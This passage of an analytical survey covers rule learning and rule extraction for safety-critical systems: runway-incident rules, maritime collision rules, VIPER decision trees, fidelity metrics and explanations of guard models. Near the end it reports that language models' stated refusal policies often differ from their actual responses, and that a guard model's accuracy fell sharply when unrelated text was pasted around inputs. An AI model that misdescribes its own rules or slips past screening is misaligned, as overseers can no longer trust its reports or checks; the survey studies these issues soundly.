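Both models have to use the experts' list of 13 predicates. One is `collision`, and two label examples as positive or negative. The other ten describe a situation. Seven of these describe what an aircraft is doing, such as landing, taking off, crossing or waiting, and three describe how two runways relate.

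Language models make mistakes, so the evidence and the rules go through four levels of checks.

| Level | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extraction | The model's output is valid code and makes sense | Try again, up to three attempts, then discard the report or image |
| 2. Pair | Popper can find rules that fit one incident report and one routine scene together | Discard the pair |
| 3. Collection | After adding the pair to those already accepted, Popper can still find rules that fit every example | Remove examples from the new pair until the rules fit, or discard the pair |
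| 4. Rule | The rule on its own entails at least 20% as many positive examples as the best-supported rule does | Delete the rule |

Level 3 adds the pairs in date order. If it discards too many, the program tries again with the pairs shuffled and keeps the best attempt. A remedy like this is needed because the method keeps earlier pairs when later ones conflict with them, so one bad early pair can make it reject good later ones. Shuffling reduces this problem but is not guaranteed to find the largest set of pairs that agree.

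A more worrying weakness is that levels 2 and 3 can't distinguish a model's mistake from a real hazard that the vocabulary can't describe. Suppose a crossing ten seconds before a landing is an incident and a crossing two minutes before is routine. The vocabulary has no predicate for time, so the models might write the same facts for both. No rule could then separate the two, and the program would discard evidence as inconsistent even though both records are accurate.

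The deletions at level 4 can remove warnings but never create them, because the rules contain no "not". The rule set gave no false alarms on the accepted training examples before the deletions, so it gives none afterwards, though it may still give them on new traffic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the deletions can make the rule set miss hazards. If the best-supported rule covers 100 incidents, level 4 deletes a rule that covers 19, even if no other rule covers those 19.

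The threshold is based only on the number of incidents, so a rule about a rare pattern is deleted whether the pattern could kill hundreds of people or only delay a departure. Some of the deleted rules are surely products of noise, but an expert could look through them in an afternoon, which seems better than deleting them automatically.

### The test on 38 scenarios

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 runway scenarios, including 28 real incidents and ten that they constructed to represent common patterns. The scenarios provided 44 positive (dangerous) and 44 negative examples. With 300 incident reports, World2Rules learned 15 rules and caught 39 of the 44 dangerous cases (88.6% recall) with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 94.0%.

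The most informative comparison is with a version that ran Popper once on all the extracted data and then pruned the rules, without the checks at levels 2 and 3. It had the same predicates and search limits, but its F1 score was only 50.8%. It also gave no false alarms, so it must have caught 15 of the 44 dangerous cases. The full method caught 16 with ten reports, for an F1 score of 52.5%. Using 300 reports without the checks therefore gave about the same result as using ten with them. This is good evidence that the checks work, despite what they discard.

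The comparison with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, is much weaker. GPT-4o scored 70.4% when it wrote rules directly from the incident reports. It was given no data on normal traffic and no program to check its drafts, so it had little chance to learn where a warning would be wrong. The 23.6-point gap therefore reflects the extra data and repeated checking as well as ILP. A 2026 model with the same data and a way to test its rules might do much better.

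The test is also small. If the examples were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the recall would run from about 76% to 95%, but they aren't fully independent, because the 88 examples come from 38 scenarios. Zero false alarms in 44 negative examples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. At an airport with several hundred landings a day, even a 1% rate would mean several false alarms a day, and controllers might start to ignore the system.

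Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of rules by hand, using the same predicates, and it scored 100%. They wrote it to confirm that the vocabulary could express every test case, so comparing its score with that of the learned rules isn't fair, and the same experts might have missed things in scenarios they hadn't seen. But the result does show that the vocabulary didn't cause the five missed cases. Either the accepted reports contained nothing similar, or Popper learned rules that were too narrow, or the pruning removed the rules that would have caught them.

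The perfect score also raises the question of whether the learning was worthwhile. Choosing the right ten predicates is already much of the work, and experts who can do that may also be able to write 15 rules. Learning would be more valuable if it found a pattern that the experts had overlooked. The three rules that Wang and colleagues print all match recognised types of runway incident, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the learning found such a pattern.

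The biggest gap between the test and the planned use is time. The rules describe a single moment, but Lindahl describes a plan to apply them to predicted movements. The 38 scenarios don't test how the rules perform when a prediction is wrong or a conflict appears and disappears within seconds.

### Collision rules at sea

Maritime law is a useful test of rule learning because the correct answer is sometimes known in advance. Treloar, Varghese and colleagues used an ILP system called PyGol to learn parts of the international collision regulations (COLREGs) in *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*. PyGol first writes the most specific rule that describes each example, then looks for shorter, more general versions.

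One of the rules Treloar and colleagues wanted to learn was the rule for overtaking. A vessel is overtaking another if it approaches from between 112.5 and 247.5 degrees, measured clockwise from the other vessel's bow. They divided the circle into 32 numbered sectors of 11.25 degrees, and their handwritten version of the rule covers sectors 10 to 22. From two positive and three negative examples, PyGol learned that one vessel is overtaking another if `risk_collision` is true of the pair and the first vessel is in any sector from 12 to 22, as seen from the second.

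The lower boundary is 12 instead of 10. The positive examples were in sectors 12 and 22, and the negative examples outside the arc were in sectors 9 and 23. A lower boundary of 10, 11 or 12 would fit these examples equally well, and PyGol chose the narrowest range. More examples would fix this, as Treloar and colleagues say. They call the difference minor, but it could matter in practice. Their handwritten rules treat any risky encounter as a crossing if it is neither overtaking nor head-on. Under the learned rule, a vessel that overtakes another from about 120 degrees would therefore count as crossing. Because the other vessel would be on its port side, the rules would require it to hold its course when it should keep clear.

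The handwritten version isn't exact either. Sector 10 begins at 106.875 degrees, so the rule includes almost six degrees outside the legal arc. Turning a measurement into named categories introduces some error of this kind, and a reader who sees only "sector 10" won't notice it.

The second experiment is more interesting because it uses case law. The Thomaseverett collided with the Esso Chittagong after holding its course, as a vessel in its position normally should. The court found the Thomaseverett at fault because the Esso Chittagong had priority, as it was in a narrow channel and constrained by its draught (the depth of water it needs). From three examples modelled on this case, PyGol learned an exception for crossing vessels with this priority. People write many rules first and discover the exceptions in court, so this seems a natural use for ILP. However, three examples with no separate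 test can only illustrate the idea.

In both experiments, someone else still has to make the hardest judgement. Treloar and colleagues haven't yet defined the predicate `risk_collision`, which appears in the overtaking rule. They note that the 1972 convention rejected a proposal to base risk of collision only on how close the vessels would come to each other. Their scenes are also static.

Experts who write maritime rules by hand specify timing. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adapts a published formalisation in which an encounter must persist for a set period before the rule applies. The vessel that must give way then has to manoeuvre within a time limit t and resolve the collision risk within 2t.

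### Learning rules about time

To learn such rules from data, a program needs recordings of whole runs. These often contain errors, for example because a sensor failed for a few seconds. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for such errors by treating each recording as a group of possible originals. If at most one entry is wrong, a recording of two properties over two steps has five possible originals: the recording itself and four versions with one entry flipped. The program looks for the shortest temporal formula that fits at least one possible original of each recording, but the formula may fail to do so for a set share of the recordings (up to 25% in the first experiment).

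They first tested the method on an air-conditioning system with a known rule:

always ((hot and occupied) ⇒ next air-conditioning on)

where "next" refers to the following step. In three of four trials, the program learned this instead:

always (air-conditioning on ⇒ occupied)

The learned rule reverses the direction of the original and omits the temperature. People sitting all day in a dangerously hot room with the air-conditioning off would not violate it, but cooling the room before they arrived would. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge the reversal but count the result as a partial recovery, which seems generous for a safety rule.

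The program also received six common patterns. It learned "not x" from recordings of a system that obeyed "always not x", so "the burner must never be on" would become "the burner must be off at the start". None of the ten formulas learned in the two experiments was equivalent to the original. Fahim and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and an older method that didn't allow for errors did worse. Still, a short formula with familiar words can look right to a reader who doesn't know the original.

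An expert's demonstrations show only acceptable behaviour, so they don't reveal which alternatives the expert avoided on purpose. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) got better results by generating the missing bad examples. The method alternates between two programs. One searches for a temporal formula that every demonstration satisfies and that earlier robot behaviour often violates. The other trains a simulated robot to maximize reward while obeying the formula. If the robot earns more reward through a shortcut the expert never took, that shortcut becomes a negative example in the next round. This assumes that the expert avoided the shortcut because of a rule, but the expert may simply not have thought of it.

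From 20 demonstrations, the method learned a navigation rule almost identical to the true one: stay away from red areas, and from blue areas until you reach a green one. The learned distances were 0.205 for red and 0.267 for blue, against true values of 0.2 and 0.25. In a new environment, 1.3% of the runs that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one. For a rule about visiting three areas in order, the figure was 18.5%.

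In one task, a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole. In new settings, the robot violated the true rule in 63.3% of runs. In an example that counted only runs that obeyed the learned rule, it violated the true rule in 11.2%. Most of the violations therefore seem to come from the robot not following a fairly good learned rule. Cho and colleagues partly blame their training method, which lets the robot trade some violations for reward, and add that a violation lasting a single step makes the whole run count as a failure.

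### Whose knowledge the rules describe

None of these rules describes what a trained network has learned about danger. The runway rules come from events at airports, and World2Rules uses its language model only to turn reports into facts. If an airport already had a neural network that detected collisions, the method would produce the same rules however well that network worked. The method of Cho and colleagues comes closest, because it would describe a trained robot's behaviour if the demonstrations came from that robot.

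The same search can describe a network's behavior if the network's outputs are used as the labels. If an engineer shows the network the four runway scenes and it gives a warning only in scene 2, scene 1 becomes a negative example, as it did when the clerk misfiled it. Popper then returns the same rule about stopped aircraft. The rule is still dangerous to use at an airport, but it fits the network's outputs on all four scenes and gives the engineer a reason to check whether the network fails to warn about aircraft that keep moving.

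## Extracting rules from a trained network and measuring their fidelity

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection from/into Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Sabbatini, Agiollo and colleagues, 2022) reviews roughly 90 methods for describing what a network has learned. Such methods are either pedagogical, fitting a readable model to the network's outputs on a set of cases, or decompositional, translating the network's internal units into rules.

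Translating a unit can give an exact rule. Suppose a unit has three yes-or-no inputs, each counting as 1 or 0, and becomes active when

4 × landing + 3 × crossing + 2 × fog > 6

Landing and crossing together give 7, which is enough to activate the unit. Landing and fog give only 6, and crossing and fog give 5. The unit is therefore active exactly when one aircraft is landing and another is crossing, with or without fog.

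This gets difficult quickly as inputs are added, because three binary inputs have 8 combinations and 30 have more than a billion. Most inputs in a real network are also the outputs of other units, and superposition makes it hard to name what those units detect. An exact rule about unit 212 is little use to an auditor if nobody can say what unit 212 detects.

The querying approach avoids this by ignoring the units. An early example is TREPAN, an algorithm from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), which queries a network and builds a decision tree that approximates its answers. Craven's thesis (1996) treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network supplies the labels. An airport may have only a few dozen incidents on record, but an engineer can invent thousands of scenes and label them all by running them through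 the network. For kinds of scenes that nobody tried, however, the tree's predictions of the network's answers are only guesses.

### VIPER

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapted querying to networks trained for control by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each state of the world.

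Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier because each action affects what happens next. A decision tree that acts slightly differently from the network soon reaches states that the network never visited, and the tree's training data has no examples of what to do there. Some of the tree's mistakes also matter far more than others.

VIPER, their algorithm, deals with both problems. It uses two quantities. Q(s,a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the network's policy. V(s) is the total from following the network's policy straight away. The steps are:

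1. Collect: run the network for several episodes, and record each state along with the network's action.
2. Weight: give each state the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there.
3. Fit: draw a sample of the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Repeat: run the new tree, record the states it reaches, label them with the network's actions, add them to the data and return to step 2.
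5. Select: after a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Suppose a car is on an empty road, where the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9.9, so the state's weight is the difference, 0.1. In front of a pedestrian, braking is worth 10 and accelerating −90, so the weight is 100. If both states are equally common in the recordings, the pedestrian state appears 1,000 times as often in the sample, and the tree must choose correctly there to fit the sample well.

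The weights depend on the reward, so if the designers set no penalty for near misses, states with near misses get no extra weight. For networks that provide no Q, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight then measures how unlikely the network is to take its least likely action, not how much damage that action would do.

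They also prove that plain agreement can favour the worse policy. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize is behind a side exit one step before the left end, and a slightly smaller prize is at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. In a 100-step version, a policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy at 99 steps, but it walks past the exit and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees at only one step and gets nearly the full prize.

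The trees did well on simple games. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21. An older method that doesn't use the weights needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get the same score.

Trees are also much easier to check than networks. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the state of a Pong game could change before the controller's action might change. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained for the comparison, a specialised solver took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour. For a cart balancing a pole, the logic solver Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten time steps under a simplified version of the physics.

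VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a toy version of Pong with one paddle and a wall. The tree played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a starting position from which it would lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding a test at the top of the tree, and separately by lengthening the paddle. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

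The extraction introduced this fault, and the test games didn't reveal it. The original network may have had other faults. The final proof covers only the repaired tree, so only someone who uses that tree in place of the network benefits from it.

### Larger trees and shorter rule sets

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies tree extraction to a more complicated system, teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for targets on a grid. In a team of five, each drone's tree had about 1,800 decision nodes and agreed with the network on 97.9% of held-out states.

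Agreement depended heavily on the vocabulary of features. With only the 14 numbers that each drone observes, it was 78.2%. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range, raised it to 97.9%. Increasing the maximum depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the size of the trees but added only 0.4 percentage points to the agreement.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's larger trees because nobody can follow 1,800 tests in their head, although a program can always list the tests behind an action. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes by tracing the paths to collision-prone outcomes. These subtrees are manageable to read, but an auditor who reads only those paths won't notice a dangerous state that the tree sends down a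 different path.

Another successor to VIPER, MoËT, combines several trees. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward, and Z3 can check the resulting model. *SPOT* (2025), also a successor, optimises a tree directly for reward instead of copying a network. The tree is itself the policy, so there is no source network to measure its fidelity against.

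ILP gives much shorter descriptions. Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, applied it to a simulated car trained to put pedestrians' safety first. They turned each pair of a state and an action into two examples, one with the action that the car took and one with the actions that it didn't take. To cover the first, the rules must derive the action, and to cover the second, they must derive none of the actions in it. The program learned three rules, which covered about 70% of the examples. With the variables renamed, one of them is

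```
move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 1, ped_pos(D,P), P > 2.
```

where D is a direction and G and P are distances. They say that the rules reflect the priority on pedestrians. A reader could easily take this one to mean "move fast if no pedestrian is within two cells". But it requires only that some pedestrian in that direction is more than two cells away. There were two pedestrians in the simulation. If one were a single cell ahead and the other three cells ahead, the rule would still tell the car to move fast.

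The three rules also leave out obstacles. When Veronese and colleagues used them to drive the car, it hit obstacles an average of 0.33 times per run, while the original agent never did. Collisions with pedestrians were about as frequent as with the original agent. An auditor who read only the rules wouldn't know that the original agent avoided obstacles.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, used a similar method on warehouse robots. They report an "activation rate", which measures how often the rules derive an action when an agent performs it. It peaked at almost 30%, so the rules missed most of what the robots did. Even that figure may overstate how well the rules match the robots' behavior, because the measure has no penalty for deriving extra actions. Rules that derived every action in every state would score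 100%. Veronese and colleagues describe the printed rules as apparently meaningful, and they do look sensible, but that is poor evidence that the robots follow them.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Let f(x) be the network's verdict on case x, r(x) the verdict of the rules, and y(x) the correct answer. Over n cases,

fidelity = (number of cases with r(x) = f(x)) / n
accuracy = (number of cases with r(x) = y(x)) / n

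Suppose a network fails to recognise conflicts in fog. An auditor of the network needs high-fidelity rules, which also fail in fog. Rules that recognise conflicts in fog would make a better alarm, despite their lower fidelity.

For yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity and accuracy constrain each other only loosely. Suppose the network is 95% accurate and the rules have 95% fidelity. The rules are 100% accurate if they differ from the network exactly where it is wrong, but 90% accurate if they differ only where it is right.

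When a network chooses among more than two actions, some disagreements between it and the extracted rules are harmless. For example, a warehouse robot can turn right once or left three times and end up facing the same way. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) allows for this by extracting rules that can recommend several equally good actions.

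### A rare hazard in 10,000 scenes

Fidelity is most misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose a network classifies 100 of 10,000 scenes as hazardous, and an extracted rule set flags 40 of those and 50 others. The rule set agrees with the network on 98.9% of scenes, even though it misses 60 of the 100 that the network classifies as hazardous.

| | Network: hazardous | Network: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
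| Rules: hazardous | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Rules: safe | 60 | 9,850 | 9,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The verdicts match in 40 + 9,850 = 9,890 scenes, so fidelity is 98.9%. Yet the rules miss 60 of the 100 hazards. An empty rule set, which never warns, would match the network in all 9,900 safe scenes and score 99.0%.

To see why, split fidelity into two parts. Let h be the share of scenes that the network classifies as hazardous, R the share of those that the rules also flag (the recall), and S the share of the other scenes that the rules also leave unflagged. Then

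fidelity = h × R + (1 − h) × S

Here h is 0.01, R is 0.40 and S is 9,850/9,900, or about 0.995. Raising R from 0 to 1 would add only one percentage point to fidelity, so fidelity depends almost entirely on the safe scenes.

R and S should therefore be reported separately, along with precision, the share of the rules' warnings that match the network's. Without precision, the 99.5% for S would hide the fact that more than half of the rules' warnings are ones the network wouldn't give.

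| Measure | Extracted rules | Empty rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall on hazards (R) | 40% | 0% |
| Agreement on safe scenes (S) | 99.5% | 100% |
| Precision | 44% | undefined |

Precision changes with the frequency of hazards. If R and S stayed the same but only one scene in 1,000 were hazardous, precision would fall from 44% to about 7%. A report should therefore give the four counts in the first table, so that readers can work out the rest.

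Someone who needs a single number can weight the errors by severity, much as VIPER does. If missing a hazard is c times as bad as giving an extra warning, the extracted rules have a total weighted error of 60c + 50 and the empty set has 100c. The extracted rules are better whenever c is greater than 1.25. Plain fidelity weights both errors equally (c = 1), which few people would choose for a runway.

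The counts don't show which hazards the rules miss, but with only 110 disagreements in total, an engineer can simply look at each one.

Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between their trees and networks occurred when a drone had at least three others in range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. How often the trees disagreed with the networks at that distance also depends on how often drones were that close. The trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1% of states, so disagreements close to another drone made up about 0.15% of all states. If drones were that close in 10% of states, the trees would disagree with the networks in about 1.5% of those states. If drones were that close in only 1% of states, the figure would be about 15%.

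### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the rules and the network agree in every one of n test cases. The true rate of disagreement, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 cases, the bound is about 0.3%. With 10,000, it is about 0.03%.

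Like fidelity, this bound is a weak check on rare hazards. If only 100 of the 10,000 scenes are hazardous, the bound on the share of hazards that the rules miss is about 3/100, or 3%. To lower it to 0.1%, a tester would need 3,000 hazardous scenes, which would mean collecting about 300,000 scenes from ordinary traffic. Querying helps because the tester can construct hazardous scenes, but the bound then applies only to scenes of that kind.

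The cases also have to be independent. Ten thousand video frames from 50 landings provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate landings. If somebody changes the rules after looking at the disagreements, the tester has to draw a fresh sample, because the same cases can't show that the new version works.

The calculation applies only to cases like those in the sample. Ten thousand daytime scenes without a disagreement put no limit on the disagreement rate at night. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge a similar limitation. Their drones started in random positions, so their results don't cover drones that start in a cluster or at the boundary.

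A perfect test record can be weak evidence, as toy Pong shows. Bastani and colleagues scored the original network over 50 games, but even 50 perfect games are compatible with losing up to 6% of the time, even if future games start the same way as the tests. Z3 found the tree's losing position because it searched all the permitted starting positions instead of sampling them.

### Whether to explain opaque systems at all

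Rudin argues that nobody should rely on extracted explanations when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use it and discard the model, so an explanation used alongside a model must be wrong about the model in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which tenth, a reader can't trust it in any particular case.

Even perfect agreement on verdicts wouldn't show that the explanation and the network base them on the same factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could imitate a score that doesn't. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of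 predictions", which is a fair name for most extracted rules, including the three about the car.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data.

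When the rules are themselves the policy, reading them can also reveal faults without any testing. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents of this kind, and their rules for stacking blocks had no instruction for when every block is on the floor. The rules still took some effort to read because the program had invented concepts with names like "pred1".

One common reply is that readable models perform worse. Sabbatini and colleagues say that a number of experts have observed this trade-off, and they offer extraction as a way around it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) provides some evidence for the trade-off in control tasks. It compares networks with trees extracted from them, up to a maximum size of 1,024. These are average rewards, before any pruning:

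| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees do about as well as the networks on the simple tasks and better on landing, although the landing scores vary a lot. On running and walking, they lose about half the reward. Rudin's evidence comes mainly from prediction in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and these results suggest it doesn't extend to every control problem.

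But the table measures the performance lost by copying a network, which may be more than a readable tree has to lose. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't perform as well as possible for their size. Bastani and colleagues lost only 4% of the reward on a version of the running task, though with a weaker network and a tree of 9,757 nodes. However, a tree of size 1,024 is too big for a person to follow, so a readable tree might do even worse than the table suggests.

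Building a readable model from the start doesn't remove the problem of rare hazards either. Rudin describes a method that minimises the share of cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including. A rule that caught every instance of a hazard found in 0.5% of cases would be left out. The designer has to give the hazard cases more weight, just as someone measuring fidelity does.

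Perception is a harder problem for Rudin's position. The Pong network worked from images, but the tree extracted from it received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification needs a description in those terms. Something still has to extract the numbers from the image, usually another network. Readable rules that use that network's outputs don't make it any more readable, and its concepts may not mean what their names suggest.

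Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but thinks designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy, for example through reasoning from similar cases. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this approach. It describes VIPER as limited to problems with few inputs. Its own method learns prototypes, which are representative examples for each action. An auditor can look at the prototypes but can't prove much from them, because the network's learned measure of similarity determines which prototype a new scene matches.

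The dispute matters less when the extracted rules are good enough to replace the network. The repaired Pong tree is a readable model of the kind Rudin wants, and the network was only a means of training it. When the rules aren't good enough, they can still help engineers find faults in the network, but they shouldn't be the reason anyone considers it safe. Rudin proposes that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how well readable models perform. For a safety system, that would be a reasonable minimum, provided the report gives results on hazards separately.

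## Stating a language model's safety policy in words

The trees and rules extracted from game-playing and driving networks took a short list of measurements as input, such as the speed of a ball or the distance to a pedestrian. A language model can receive any text, and no such list covers every possible request, so researchers usually write its safety policy in ordinary sentences.

Much of a language model's safety policy comes from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the ones they chose. The data usually contain the choice but not the reason for it. Researchers can get a readable policy by inferring rules from the choices, summarising the outputs of a model that classifies text as harmful or not, or asking the language model itself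 what its rules are.

### Principles inferred from choices

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses it to choose between responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, taking a set of choices and looking for the list of principles that best reproduces them.

To score a list c, they give it to a language model, have the model choose a response from each pair, and compare the results with the original choices:

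agreement(c) = (number of pairs where the model's choice matches the original) / (number of pairs)

The goal is the highest agreement that a list of at most n principles can reach. This is a kind of fidelity, with a set of recorded choices in place of the source system. The search has five steps:

1. Generate: show a language model one pair and the choice, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat for the other pairs.
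2. Cluster: turn the principles into embeddings and group the similar ones.
3. Sample: keep one principle from each group, at random.
4. Test: have a model apply each principle to each pair and record a vote for the first response, the second response or neither.
5. Filter: drop the principles that don't help to reproduce the choices, and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top n.

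The 10% threshold can drop principles about rare dangers, just as World2Rules deletes rules that cover few incidents. Users can lower the threshold, but this helps only partly, because step 5 can still rank these principles low. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pairs include a response that explains how to build a weapon, and the annotators always choose the other response. A principle against such explanations is right all 20 times and scores 20. A principle in favour of long responses that is right 520 times and wrong 380 times scores 140, so it ranks higher.

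Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that people had compared. GPT-4o with a constitution reproduced the original choices about as well as GPT-4o with an instruction to pick the better response. High agreement here is therefore no evidence for the principles, because the model's default choices already matched the annotators' preferences. The empty rule set that matched a network in 99% of scenes shows the same problem. The gain over the same model with no constitution is a better measure.

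Reversing every choice gave a clearer result. Agreement with the reversed choices was 27% without a constitution. A constitution learned from 65 pairs raised it to 66% on 65 new pairs. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, agreement was 34% without a constitution and 61% with one. The principles therefore carry information about the choices, although 66% agreement leaves a third of them unexplained. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed choices with the same constitutions.

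Without the testing and filtering steps, the constitutions did no better than chance in the experiments with reversed choices. A language model can produce a plausible reason for nearly any choice, and most of those reasons don't predict the next choice.

The method seems most useful for finding preferences that nobody would have put in a policy. On about 13,000 comparisons from three datasets, a principle favouring numbered lists matched the recorded preference in 62% to 73% of the pairs where it applied. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched it in 57% or 58% on two of the datasets and 52% on the third. Findeis and colleagues caution that these are correlations. People may like numbered lists, or good answers may happen to contain them.

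### Rules that summarise a judge's verdicts

Companies often screen text with a guard model, a language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) try to describe a guard model's whole policy as a set of rules.

The first step is to explain individual verdicts. For example, a guard model wrongly labels a cooking question about removing fish heads as harmful. A second language model suggests concepts that would support each verdict. LIME finds the words that most affected the guard model's decision, and a language model discards any concept that those words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the question is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

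The second stage merges thousands of such concepts into a few. A program groups similar concepts, a language model suggests labels for each group, and a fact-checking program picks the label that follows from the most concepts in the group. After several rounds, the remaining concepts become rules of the form

harmful IF concept DESPITE counter-concept 1, counter-concept 2, ...

This form is easy to misread. Gajcin and colleagues apply a rule only when the text contains the concept and at least one of the counter-concepts, so "harmful if violence despite fictional setting" covers violence in fiction but not violence outside it. A reader would probably assume it covers both. The rule set may also contain "harmless if fictional setting despite violence", which matches exactly the same stories.

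They tested the method on two guard models and seven datasets of harmful content. The rules matched 71% to 98% of Granite Guardian's verdicts and 57% to 97% of Llama Guard's. A simpler method, which fits a decision tree to important words, never beat the rules on Granite Guardian, but equalled or beat them on six of the seven datasets for Llama Guard. These match rates overstate the word tree's advantage on Llama Guard. On XSTest, a dataset that mixes safe and unsafe prompts, the word tree matched 63% of Llama Guard's verdicts and the rules matched 60%, but the word tree's F1 score was only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for the rules. The word tree had evidently either missed nearly everything that Llama Guard labelled harmful or raised many false alarms.

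The highest percentages also need some discounting because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests. A single rule that called everything harmful would match most verdicts of any guard model that flags most of these requests. XSTest better shows how well the rules separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the rules matched 74% of Granite Guardian's verdicts on it.

Gajcin and colleagues see it as an advantage that rewording the text hardly affects the rules. When they pasted unrelated material around the texts in one dataset, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This is useful to somebody who wants a better filter but a problem for an auditor, because the rules are supposed to describe the guard model and don't share its serious weakness.

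They also asked 18 colleagues to predict the guard model's verdicts on ten prompts. Those who had seen the rules were right 60% of the time, and those who had seen the word-based explanations were right 58% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. Guessing would give about 50%, and there was no comparison group without explanations. Participants still rated the rules as significantly more useful, so people may trust this kind of explanation more than it helps them.

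### Asking the model for its rules

The cheapest approach is to ask. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models about 45 categories of potentially harmful request. For each category, the model had to give its default response, the conditions under which it refuses, the conditions under which it helps, whether the framing of a request matters, and a one-sentence summary. A judge model then sorted the answers into types:

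- absolute: refuse every request in the category
- conditional: help if a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose, and otherwise refuse
- adaptive, or framing-sensitive: help if a stated condition holds and the framing is right, for example fictional
- opaque: too vague to test, or no description at all

The logical formula for the adaptive type has no "otherwise" case. Mittal's scoring adds one by counting a refusal as the correct response whenever a request lacks the condition and the framing.

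In fresh conversations that didn't mention the stated rules, the models then received requests from three benchmarks. Together they gave 47,496 responses. The consistency score for a category is the share of testable requests where the response matches the stated rule. GPT-4.1, for example, stated that it refuses all requests involving threats and intimidation, but it refused 72 of 207, which gives a score of 72/207 = 0.35. These are the results for all categories:

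| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.29 |
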